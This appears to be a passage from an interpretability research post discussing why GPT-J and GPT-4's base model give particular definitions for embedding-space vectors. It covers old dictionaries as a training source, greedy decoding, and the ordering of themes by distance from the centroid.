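Some of the definitions seem to come from old reference works. With the dictionary prompt, GPT-J described the eldest son of "the present king, George III", although George III died in 1820. It also described a head covering worn by women in the East Indies. Old dictionaries and encyclopaedias are out of copyright and many copies are online, so different models could easily have learned from the same ones. This would also explain why GPT-J's definitions so rarely mention modern technology.

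Choosing the most likely token at every step can turn a vague definition into a specific one. Suppose that after "a member of the Church of", the model gives "Jesus Christ" a probability of 35% and "England" 30%. At temperature 0, it always picks "Jesus Christ", and "of Latter-day Saints" then follows almost automatically. Few continuations compete at this point in GPT-4's base model. With one longer prompt at temperature 0.5, over 30% of its answers named the Latter-day Saints and nearly all the others named the Church of England.

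The many definitions that mention communist parties may have a similar cause, although mwatkins doubted that training text could explain them. This explanation depends on how often a party's name follows "a member of the", and English speakers usually say "a Democrat" rather than "a member of the Democratic Party", and "a Republican" likewise. GPT-J's training text, the Pile, is public, so anyone could count these phrases.

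Such counts might explain individual phrases, but no account yet predicts which themes appear or in what order. The geometry does not explain why animals appear at about 1.2 from the centroid and plants only at 2.4, or why so many objects are small, round and yellowish-white. The default account could be extended to predict the order. If likelier answers require a smaller contribution from the vector, themes should appear in order of their probability for the empty string, starting with the likeliest. Sampling GPT-J's answers to the empty string a few thousand times at temperature 1 would give that ranking. The extended account would still take the themes as given, and it could not explain why the centroid is defined as a non-member of a group while the origin is defined as a member.
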